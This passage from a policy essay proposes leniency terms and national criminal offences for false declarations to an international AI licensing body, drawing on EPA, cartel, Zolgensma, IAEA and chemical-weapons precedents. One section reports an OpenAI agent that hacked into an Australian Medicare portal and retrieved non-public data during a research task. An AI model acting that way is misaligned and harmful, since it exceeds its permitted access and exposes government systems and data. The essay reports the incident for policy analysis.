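| EPA Audit Policy | Companies that find their own violations, unless these are repeats or caused serious harm | 21 days after discovery | A written disclosure, with the violation normally corrected within 60 days | All of the punitive part of the fine, or 75% if a systematic audit didn't find the violation |
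| Export controls | Any company | Before the government learns of it elsewhere | A short first notice, then a full account within 180 days | About half of the starting penalty; minor cases usually end with a warning or no action |
| Criminal Division policy | Companies without aggravating circumstances, such as recent similar offences | Before an imminent threat of discovery | All relevant facts, including who was involved | Prosecution |

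Under the EPA and Criminal Division policies, the company still has to give up its profit from the offence. That seems fair, but it would keep Company X silent if the maximum fine were $1.8 billion, because returning its $500 million profit would cost more than the $360 million it expects to lose by saying nothing. A company that must return its profit has a financial reason to come forward only if the expected penalty is larger than the profit.

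Since 2024, the export-control rules have also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. This strengthens the incentive to disclose without lowering the penalty for those who do.

Researchers have studied the EPA's policy more than any other to see whether companies that confess improve. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor, often paperwork failures. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that plants were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, so the policy seems to work best alongside inspections. The same researchers later found (2011) that plants that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves then complied better and polluted less. The EPA had also started inspecting these plants less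 often, which the results suggest was right.

But plants choose whether to disclose, and those that do may already have been improving. The finding about minor violations is more worrying for a licensing body. If Company X voluntarily corrected ten wrong dates, reviewers might come to trust it, which would make it easier for the company to hide three bad test results.

### Why cartel leniency fits a single applicant badly

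Antitrust leniency is the most admired of these schemes, and it seems to work. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied every US cartel prosecution over 20 years. Because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, he reasoned that discoveries should jump just after a better leniency policy begins, then fall below their old level if fewer cartels form. The data fitted this pattern. His estimates imply that the 1993 policy raised the detection rate by roughly 60% and cut the formation rate by about as much. Research on the European Commission's first programme, from 1996, found no clear sign that it had made collusion harder, although the Commission improved the programme in 2002.

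The policy works because only the first cartel member to confess gets a full pardon, so each has to worry that another will confess first. Suppose investigators have a 20% chance of catching a company, and each of its four partners independently has a 15% chance of confessing. The chance that the cartel is exposed then rises from 20% to about 58%. With a fine of $1.8 billion, the company's average cost of staying silent rises from $360 million to about $1.05 billion.

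Company X has no partners in its false application, so nobody else can confess first and claim the pardon, and its chance of being caught stays at 20%. Even in cartels, where a partner could confess first, economists estimate that 80 to 90% of American leniency applications arrive after the Justice Department has opened an investigation.

Company X's staff, contractors and testing laboratories could expose its false statements. Angelucci and Han point out that schemes for companies often also protect the employees who took part, while schemes that let employees report on their own are rare and don't deal systematically with the company's punishment. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who brings hard information about an undetected cartel. A licensing body could adapt this by offering immunity and a reward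 to the first person inside Company X who reports a false statement, even if that person helped to prepare it. The company would then have to confess before one of its engineers reported it.

A reward for staff who report false statements could pay someone for exposing a lie they helped to write, so it should exclude anyone who planned or ordered the lie. Staff may also stop raising problems with their managers if going straight to the licensing body pays better. The Criminal Division's policy offers a compromise. If an employee reports a problem both to the company and to the Department, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint.

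### AveXis and the 106 days

The gene-therapy company AveXis kept quiet about manipulated data until after the FDA had approved its product, Zolgensma, but it did eventually report itself. Zolgensma treats infants with spinal muscular atrophy, which usually kills the most severely affected before they are two. In one test, the company measured the strength of drug samples by how long mice with a similar disease lived after receiving them. On 14 March 2019, senior managers learned that an employee had accused two executives of altering data from this test, or telling others to, mainly by changing the dates on which some mice had died.

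AveXis (2019) told the FDA what it did next. The company interviewed the employee on 26 March, informed its parent company, Novartis, two days later, and hired an outside law firm in early April. It kept the investigation secret from the two executives, who could still have interfered with it. Both denied the allegations. The company put them on leave on 3 May and opened a formal quality investigation on 8 May, but still did not tell the FDA. The agency approved Zolgensma on 24 May, and the company disclosed the problem on 28 June, 106 days after the first allegation.

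In its August *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, FDA said that Zolgensma should stay on the market because the human trial results still supported it. It also said that AveXis had known of the manipulation before the approval, and that civil or criminal penalties were possible. The drug would still have won approval, but later than the target date of 31 May, according to an FDA memo described by Mezher (2019) in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma*. The memo also called the test "critical" for comparing the drug versions used in the early and late trials. AveXis argued that it had stopped using the test to release batches in June 2018 and that correcting the data hadn't turned any pass into a fail. Novartis denied that the pending approval had affected when it told regulators.

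In March 2020 the FDA closed the Zolgensma case without regulatory action. It classed its inspection as "Voluntary Action Indicated", meaning inspectors found problems too minor to require enforcement. Brennan (2020) warned in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action* that other companies might conclude they could wait for approval before reporting bad data.

The FDA's leniency is defensible because the company had reported itself and dismissed the two executives, and patients needed the drug. But AveXis reported after 106 days and got the same treatment it could have hoped for after seven, and by waiting it avoided a delay to its approval. A licensing body should penalise late confessions more heavily than early ones, especially those made after it has granted the licence.

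AveXis promised to notify the FDA in future within five business days after its quality department received any "credible" allegation about data in an application. A company can spend a long time deciding whether an allegation is credible, and AveXis had taken 39 working days. Even if the five days had started with the formal investigation on 8 May, the FDA would have known about the allegation nine days before it approved the drug.

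### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They enriched only about 200 milligrams, but some of it reached 77% uranium-235, far beyond what ordinary power reactors need. South Korea said it had discovered the experiments only that June. It reported them with its first declaration under the additional protocol, which had taken effect there in February.

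IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes a more mixed disclosure than the voluntary confession portrayed in most press accounts. South Korea had refused the agency's two requests to visit the laser laboratory, in 2002 and 2003. When inspectors visited in March 2004, they could not take samples, and officials still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Other experiments became known only after the agency had found its own evidence or started inspections.

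| Undeclared activity | What the IAEA already had | When South Korea admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | Traces in samples from 1997, confirmed in 2003 | March 2004, after the agency asked for an explanation |
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | Two refused requests to visit | August 2004, with the new declaration |
| Making uranium metal, 1980s | Part of it missing from the August declaration | During the inspections that followed |
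| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | Published information | October 2004, after an enquiry |

The agency's board discussed the case that November. In its conclusion, published by the IAEA, the board called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The board did not formally find South Korea non-compliant or refer it to the UN Security Council. The Japan Times' *Slap on the wrist for nuclear tests* described this as relatively mild treatment.

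Critics saw favouritism in the IAEA's handling of the case. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts it with the case of Iran, which then faced the threat of a referral. It also criticises the agency's report for repeating, without comment, South Korea's claim that the government hadn't known. The Arms Control Association notes that South Korea ran a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure.

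Mild treatment was probably sensible, because a harsher response would have discouraged other governments from declaring old experiments. But the agency had no published terms for leniency, so it could not easily show that it would have treated a less friendly state the same way. A licensing body will face the same suspicion of favouritism whenever it forgives a company with good political connections. Its best protection is to publish its terms for leniency in advance.

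South Korea's new declaration also gave officials an occasion to ask their scientists about the past. A licensing law could do the same by giving each developer 90 days after it takes effect to correct earlier statements about its models without a fine. The developer should have to hand over any surviving records so that its corrections can be checked. The IAEA couldn't confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made because the laboratories no longer existed.

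### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows that a developer can take weeks to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI had not filed any declaration that the incident made false. But a licence application would ask about past incidents, and an applicant that had truthfully answered "none known" in July would have needed to correct its answer in August.

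Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, uses for security tip-offs. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

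Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the 84 days from the breach. A deadline could fairly start only when the company learned of the breach, and by that measure OpenAI took 29 days. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. AveXis had given much the same reason. Checking the facts before reporting them is reasonable, but it shouldn't delay a one-line warning.

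OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this doesn't yet create a duty to report or set a start date. According to a news report reposted as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal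 penalties*, companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties.

OpenAI found the incident because it searched old logs after the attack on Hugging Face. The EPA encourages such searches by giving its largest penalty reduction to companies whose own audits find the violation, and a licensing body should do the same for developers that search their past runs.

### Draft terms for a correction window

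The duty drafted earlier gives a licence holder two working days to correct a wrong answer. The terms below let it meet that deadline with a short notice and set out what a correction would cost. They assume the maximum fine suggested earlier, which is the higher of five times the gain and 5% of turnover. For Company X, that is $3 billion.

1. **First notice.** Within two working days after anyone responsible for training, testing or the application learns that an answer may be wrong, the company tells the licensing body which answer it is. The notice goes to a monitored address and doesn't have to explain the error.
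2. **Full account.** Within 30 days the company files the right answer, states who knew what and when, and hands over the relevant logs, drafts and messages.
3. **Honest mistakes.** A company that didn't know the answer was wrong when it filed pays no fine if it meets both deadlines.
4. **Known falsehoods.** Before the licensing decision, correcting one costs only the extra review time. Afterwards, the company returns its gain plus a tenth.
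5. **Late confessions.** Once the body has begun asking about the subject, the company pays half the full fine.
6. **The licence.** The body may pause the run and review the corrected answer, but a company that meets these terms doesn't face the year's suspension.
7. **Individuals.** The company's confession doesn't protect an employee who hid the falsehood from it. The first person involved who reports independently gets immunity, unless that person planned or ordered the falsehood.

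Under the fourth term, Company X would pay $550 million to correct a known falsehood after the decision. With a 20% chance of being caught, staying silent would cost it $600 million on average, so it should confess, and it would have gained nothing by lying. But if the company thought its chance of being caught was below about 18%, it would stay silent, and for a hidden test result the chance may be only 10%. A larger discount would lead it to confess even then, but would also make the lie profitable. Rewards for whistleblowers are the better remedy, because they raise the company's estimate of its chance of being caught.

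Companies should still get some benefit from correcting a false statement after the two-day deadline. Otherwise, a company that discovers a mistake on the third day would have the same reason to hide it as if there were no correction period. A modest charge for each day of delay discourages waiting but, for a while, keeps confessing cheaper than staying silent.

### Filing low and correcting later

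The third term is the easiest to abuse. Company X could predict "moderate gains in coding", get a quick licence with light safeguards, start training, and then report that the gains were larger than expected. If an accurate forecast would have added 90 days of review, and correcting it late let the company avoid 30 of them, the company would gain about $167 million.

The simplest defence is to pause the run and make the company go through the review it avoided. That would cost the company more than an accurate forecast would have. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle for 90 days would cost $216 million, on top of the lost sales.

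A pause that expensive would also deter an honest company from correcting its forecast. The body should therefore reserve automatic pauses for corrections to facts that the company could have checked before filing, such as test results and chip counts. When only a forecast has changed, the run could continue to its next planned test while the body reviews the correction, aiming to finish within ten working days. The body could still stop the run at once if the new forecast includes a dangerous ability that the existing safeguards don't cover.

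The body should also record whether each company's corrections go up or down. If honest errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, six upward corrections in a row would happen by chance about one time in 64. But AI developers have tended to underestimate even when sincere. If 70% of honest corrections went upward, a run of six would happen about 12% of the time, which is far too often to treat as proof of cheating.

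When the body sees such a pattern, it should ask for the company's internal forecasts. If a forecast made before the filing date predicted the larger gains, the third term would no longer apply.

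## National laws that punish false declarations to an international body

Fines, suspensions and correction terms only work if someone can enforce them. An international licensing body could refuse or withdraw Company X's licence, but it would have no police to search the company's offices or arrest an engineer who had altered the access logs, and no criminal court to try the case. The International Criminal Court could not try it either, because it deals with war crimes and similar atrocities. Only a state can prosecute the company or its staff, and only if that state's law makes the lie a crime.

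Ordinary laws against false statements may not cover declarations to an international body. The general US offence, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies only to matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, so it may not cover a lie told to an international official. States that have promised to make honest declarations about chemicals and nuclear material have therefore passed special laws against false ones, and these laws are the closest models for AI.

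### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state to do. Each state must also apply that law to its nationals abroad.

A chemical company reports to its national authority, a government office that every member state has to set up, and not directly to the inspecting organisation, the OPCW. The authority combines the companies' reports into the state's declaration and sends it to the OPCW, whose inspectors then visit some of the plants. If a plant's figures are wrong, the OPCW takes this up with the state, and the state deals with the company.

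In the United States, the State Department is the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6711*. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) explain that a 1998 act lets the government require private companies to make declarations and admit inspectors. The British authority is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* notes that the duties apply to universities and individuals as well as companies.

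The state answers internationally for the declaration. OPCW (2026), for example, counted three states as late in declaring planned work with the most dangerous chemicals, regardless of who had caused the delay. A government therefore has its own reason to punish a company that lies, because the lie makes the government's declaration false too. For the same reason, it can be tempted to cover up the lie.

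The Chemical Weapons Convention requires criminal penalties for prohibited activities, such as making a weapon. For companies that break the reporting rules, the OPCW's criteria specify only "a sanction", which could be a small fine. An AI licensing treaty should require states to make the false declaration itself a crime.

### How many states have passed the laws

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the latest official count, as of 31 July 2025. The "initial measures" in the table are the minimum every member needs, including definitions, prohibitions, penalties and jurisdiction over nationals abroad.

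| Measure | States in 2013 | States in 2025 (of 193) |
|---|---|---|
| Some implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| All the initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Criminal law that reaches nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Full rules on access for inspectors | 95 | 118 |
| Full rules protecting confidential information | 94 | 127 |

Of the 63 states without complete laws, 36 have part of what they need and 27 have reported no law. The low figure for inspectors' access partly reflects states that have no chemical plants to inspect. But a third of members still lack the minimum, 28 years after the convention took effect. From 2013 to 2025 the number with complete laws rose by about two a year, and at that pace the rest would need more than 30 years.

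Even these figures may be too generous, because they rely on states' own reports. Only nine of the 27 states without a law answered the latest request for information. The count also doesn't show whether states enforce the laws they have.

The early record was much worse. An OPCW review from the convention's first years found only 26 laws that seemed comprehensive enough to work, and only 18 that applied to nationals abroad. Most of the improvement came after the OPCW began advising on draft laws and publishing each state's progress. An AI licensing body that began work on the day its treaty took effect would have almost no criminal law to support it.

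Keeping the laws up to date is harder still. In June 2020 new chemicals were added to the convention's most dangerous category. Five years later, the change had taken effect in the law of 82 states, and another 12 were working on it. Some countries had to amend their statutes because they had copied the list into them, while others referred to the convention's list. AI definitions will change much faster than lists of nerve agents. If the licensing body lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations, Company X's first part would need a licence, but in a state that had copied the old number into its statute, a false answer about that part might not be a crime. National laws should therefore refer to the body's current threshold and application form. Some constitutions restrict this because it lets an outside body change what counts as a crime. Those states would need a fast procedure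 for adopting changes.

### The offences compared

The statutes differ most on the speaker's state of mind and on whether lying to a foreign inspector counts.

| Law | State of mind | Who can be charged | Maximum prison term | Lies to international inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, information offences | Knowledge | Anyone answering an official notice or a registration rule | 2 years | Not covered by these offences |
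| UK *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* | Knowledge or recklessness | Anyone; also company officers who consented, connived or were neglectful | 2 years | Covered |
| Australia's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987* | Knowledge | Anyone, including Australians abroad | 2 years | Covered |
| US 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowledge and wilfulness | Anyone | 5 years | Only on matters within federal jurisdiction |

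The American entry is the general false-statement offence because the recordkeeping section of the chemical weapons act, *22 U.S.C. § 6745*, has no clause on false statements. That section makes it unlawful to wilfully fail to keep a required record or submit a required report. A company that submits a report with invented figures has still submitted a report, so prosecutors would probably use the general offence.

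The British act of 2000 gives effect to the Additional Protocol, the agreement that widened the IAEA's access after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It covers false statements to the British nuclear regulator and to an IAEA inspector on a visit. According to the government's explanatory note on *Section 7*, this applies whether or not the person gave the information voluntarily. That matters for an AI inspection, where an engineer may volunteer a misleading explanation.

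Ireland passed a law for the same purpose three years later. The false-statement section of its *Containment of Nuclear Weapons Act 2003* (Irish Statute Book) uses the British wording almost unchanged, including "knowingly or recklessly". States evidently copy a clause that works, and the IAEA encourages this with a 2010 handbook of model provisions for national nuclear laws. The OPCW is more cautious. Its *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) opens with a notice that its provisions are illustrations and "not meant as model provisions". An AI treaty could go further than either by putting the text of the offence in an annex, which would also make extradition easier.

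South Africa has the strictest rule on state of mind. The *Nuclear Energy Act, 1999* (acts.co.za) makes it an offence to negligently file an inaccurate return. The country's newer *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regulations, 2023* punish only false statements made knowingly, with a fine or up to 12 months in prison.

Suppose Company X's compliance officer tells an inspector that the company ran seventeen biological-weapons tests. The officer believes this, but an engineer knows that there were twenty. Under the Australian act, a company has the state of mind of the director, employee or agent who made the statement, so Company X didn't know the figure was false. Prosecutors would have to show that the engineer caused the statement, which is harder. In Britain the officer would be guilty only if aware of a risk that the figure was wrong, and managers would be liable for neglect only if the company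 had committed an offence. South Africa's negligence rule would reach the company most easily if the false figure was in a formal return. An AI offence should therefore attribute to the company what its training and testing staff know, as the licensing rules would.

Two other features of these laws would give an AI developer bad incentives. Under the British act of 2000, lying can bring two years in prison, but refusing to answer an official notice without a reasonable excuse brings only a fine, so a company with something to hide is better off refusing. In Australia, building a nuclear facility without a permit carries up to five years in prison, while lying to get the permit carries up to two.

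### Prosecutions

The maximum sentences don't show how often prosecutors use these offences. The best-known cases connected with the chemical weapons rules did not concern false declarations. US prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the implementing law for spreading irritant chemicals on the door knob, car and letterbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover an ordinary local assault. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies that had shipped isopropanol, which can be used to make sarin, to Syria without the required export licences.

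*Bond* shows that a court may read a treaty crime narrowly if it is drafted in broad or vague terms. This is another reason for the offence to cover every required answer on the form, not only statements about catastrophic risk.

Prosecutors would also need the inspector's evidence. International officials usually have immunity, so a court can't force them to testify. The British act settles one small part of this by making the regulator's certificate conclusive proof that someone was an IAEA inspector. A licensing treaty should oblige the body to hand over its records and let inspectors testify when a state prosecutes a false declaration. The body might otherwise refuse, to avoid trouble with a powerful member.

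### A state without a law, and a developer that moves

The OPCW can do little about a state that doesn't legislate. It sends reminders, offers to review drafts and runs workshops for officials. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 told the OPCW they were working on a draft, but some drafts have been stuck for years.

A licensing body has more leverage because developers want licences from it. It could refuse applications from any developer whose home state had not made false declarations a crime, which would give the developer a reason to press its government for such a law. This would work well on a government that hopes to attract AI companies, but badly on one that doesn't care whether its developers hold licences.

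If the body could not insist on this, Company X could move its headquarters to a country with no such offence and apply from there. The OPCW's overview explains that the convention's rule on nationals abroad applies to natural persons, meaning human beings, so it would not cover a company that reincorporated elsewhere. An American researcher who moved with the company would still be covered by American law, but a colleague from the new country would not. Australia's law on false statements is broader and also covers companies incorporated in Australia. Singapore's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* has sections on both false statements and conduct abroad.

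It would be better to tie jurisdiction to several facts that are hard to change together, such as where the chips are, where the signers live and where the company is incorporated. If the law looked at those facts as they stood on the filing date, a company couldn't avoid jurisdiction by moving afterwards.

An engineer might also flee abroad. Extradition treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries and carries at least a year in prison, so South Africa's 12-month maximum would barely qualify. As a fallback, the part of the Australian act on nuclear terrorism lets Australia try someone found on its territory if another treaty member has jurisdiction over the crime, even when nothing happened in Australia. If treaty members applied the same rule to false declarations, an engineer would be safe from prosecution only in countries outside the treaty.

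### A run spread over two countries

Suppose Company X trains the first part of its model in one country and the second part in another, and truthfully tells each national authority what it will do there. Neither part uses more than 10^26 operations. If each state's law covers only what happens on its territory, nobody has committed an offence.

Chemical declarations avoid much of this problem because a chemical plant stays in one place, whereas a training run can move whenever someone copies the weights. The developer should file a single application for the whole run and send a copy to the national authority of every country that hosts part of it. Each state's offence should then treat the total for the whole run as the material fact, wherever the chips are.

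The evidence would also be in two places. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority (NACWC), describes how members pledge legal assistance to each other under Article VII. Ordinary requests for legal assistance often take many months, and cloud providers may delete logs in that time. The treaty should let one state ask another to preserve logs immediately, before they settle whether to hand them over.

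Because several states could prosecute, Company X's staff could be tried more than once for the same false statement. Under the Australian provisions on nuclear terrorism, a conviction or acquittal abroad bars a second trial. That protects defendants, but a government friendly to them could abuse it by staging a quick trial that ends in acquittal. The bar should apply only if the first court had the licensing body's evidence.

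### Secrecy laws

An employment contract, a trade-secrets law or a rule on classified information may forbid an engineer to correct a false declaration. The British act of 2000 handles this well. Under it, no duty of secrecy, "whether imposed by statute or otherwise", prevents a person from giving the nuclear regulator information that they reasonably believe the IAEA is owed. A duty of secrecy also doesn't excuse anyone from complying with an official notice.

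The protection covers voluntary disclosures to the British regulator, so someone who gave the same document directly to the IAEA could not rely on that clause. An AI law should protect both kinds of disclosure, since the national authority may itself be hiding something, although no state can lift another state's secrecy law.

Companies will accept this more readily if inspectors can also keep secrets. Under the same British act, the maximum sentence for leaking a company's information is two years in prison, the same as for lying. Inspectors must respect "managed access", which lets the host shield sensitive items while answering the inspectors' question. For a frontier developer, that might mean letting an inspector compare fingerprints of the weights without copying the weights. Secrets can also leak at trial, and Australian judges can close the court and seal the file when a case involves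 sensitive nuclear technology.

A government could still classify the whole project. An applicant would then have to choose between two crimes, making a false declaration and breaching state secrecy. The applicant should be allowed to write "our government forbids us to answer this question" instead of lying. The licensing body could then refuse the licence or take the matter up with the government.

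### A government that shares in the falsehood

National laws against false declarations don't work when the government itself is lying. A prosecutor in Baghdad or Damascus would not have charged the officials who hid weapons on the government's orders. Even in a country with independent courts, the state usually exempts itself from prosecution. The Australian act binds the Crown, meaning the government, but the Crown can't be prosecuted under it. The exemption doesn't mention individual officials.

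In AI, complicity seems more likely to be passive. A government that regards Company X as a national champion might suspect that the company's forecast is too low and pass the application on without asking. To make this harder, the company should file with the national authority and the licensing body at the same time. The body would then receive the company's own statements directly, and the government could not soften them.

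When a state takes part in a false declaration, other states have to respond together. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention they can suspend a member's rights, recommend joint measures and refer serious cases to the UN Security Council. This can take years. Members suspended Syria's rights in the OPCW only in April 2021, more than seven years after its incomplete declaration, and restored them on 9 July 2026 (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). By then Syria had a new government, and the suspension probably had little to do with the country's change of course.

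Losing a vote in an international body would trouble a government with an advanced AI programme even less. But most such programmes need imported chips, foreign cloud services and foreign customers, so other states could do more harm by cutting these off. They could also suspend every licence held by developers in that country, although this would punish honest companies for their government's lie. These penalties may all fail against the one or two states that can make or buy everything they need. An honesty rule for those states would depend on verification that they can't obstruct, and on their fear that rivals will stop complying as well.

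### A draft offence for AI licence declarations

The following elements take the better parts of the existing laws and fill the gaps described above.

1. A person commits an offence by giving the licensing body, its inspectors or a national authority information that is false or misleading in a material respect, or by leaving out something that the form or a written question required. This applies to written answers, records, minuted meetings and recorded interviews.
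2. The person must have known that the information was false, misleading or incomplete, or have been aware of a serious risk of this and unreasonably gone ahead.
3. The offence covers anyone who approved the statement or supplied the false material for it, whoever signed.
4. A company has the knowledge of all its staff who are responsible for training or testing the model. An officer who consented to the company's offence, or knowingly let it happen, is also guilty.
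5. A statement about training compute is false if it is wrong for the whole run, in whatever countries the run takes place.
6. A state may prosecute if the accused was its national, its resident or a company incorporated there on the filing date, or if any part of the statement or the run was made there. It must also prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory.
7. No duty of secrecy in that state's law or in a contract prevents a person from giving relevant information to the licensing body or a national authority. Staff of either who leak it commit an offence.
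8. The maximum sentence is the same as for training without a licence, and at least five years. Deliberately refusing to answer carries the same maximum.
9. Prosecutors must honour the licensing body's published terms for people and companies that correct their own statements.

In the case of the seventeen tests, the engineer who hid the other three would be guilty under the third element, but the compliance officer, who believed the figure, would not. Company X would be guilty because its testing staff knew about the hidden tests, even though its spokesperson didn't.

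Unlike the South African act, the draft does not make negligence a crime. The licensing body can still fine the company for careless factual errors, and the threat of prison for such errors would discourage engineers from filling in the form or correcting it. However, a manager who avoids asking questions may escape prosecution, so the signers' duty to ask specific questions in writing has to cover that case.

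The sixth element carries the greatest risk of abuse. A government could arrest a foreign company's researcher at an airport for an alleged false declaration to put pressure on a rival. When the suspect's presence is the only link to the country, it would help to require a written finding from the licensing body that the statement was false. This would also let the body's members veto some genuine cases, but that seems acceptable because a state with a closer connection to the statement could still bring the charge.
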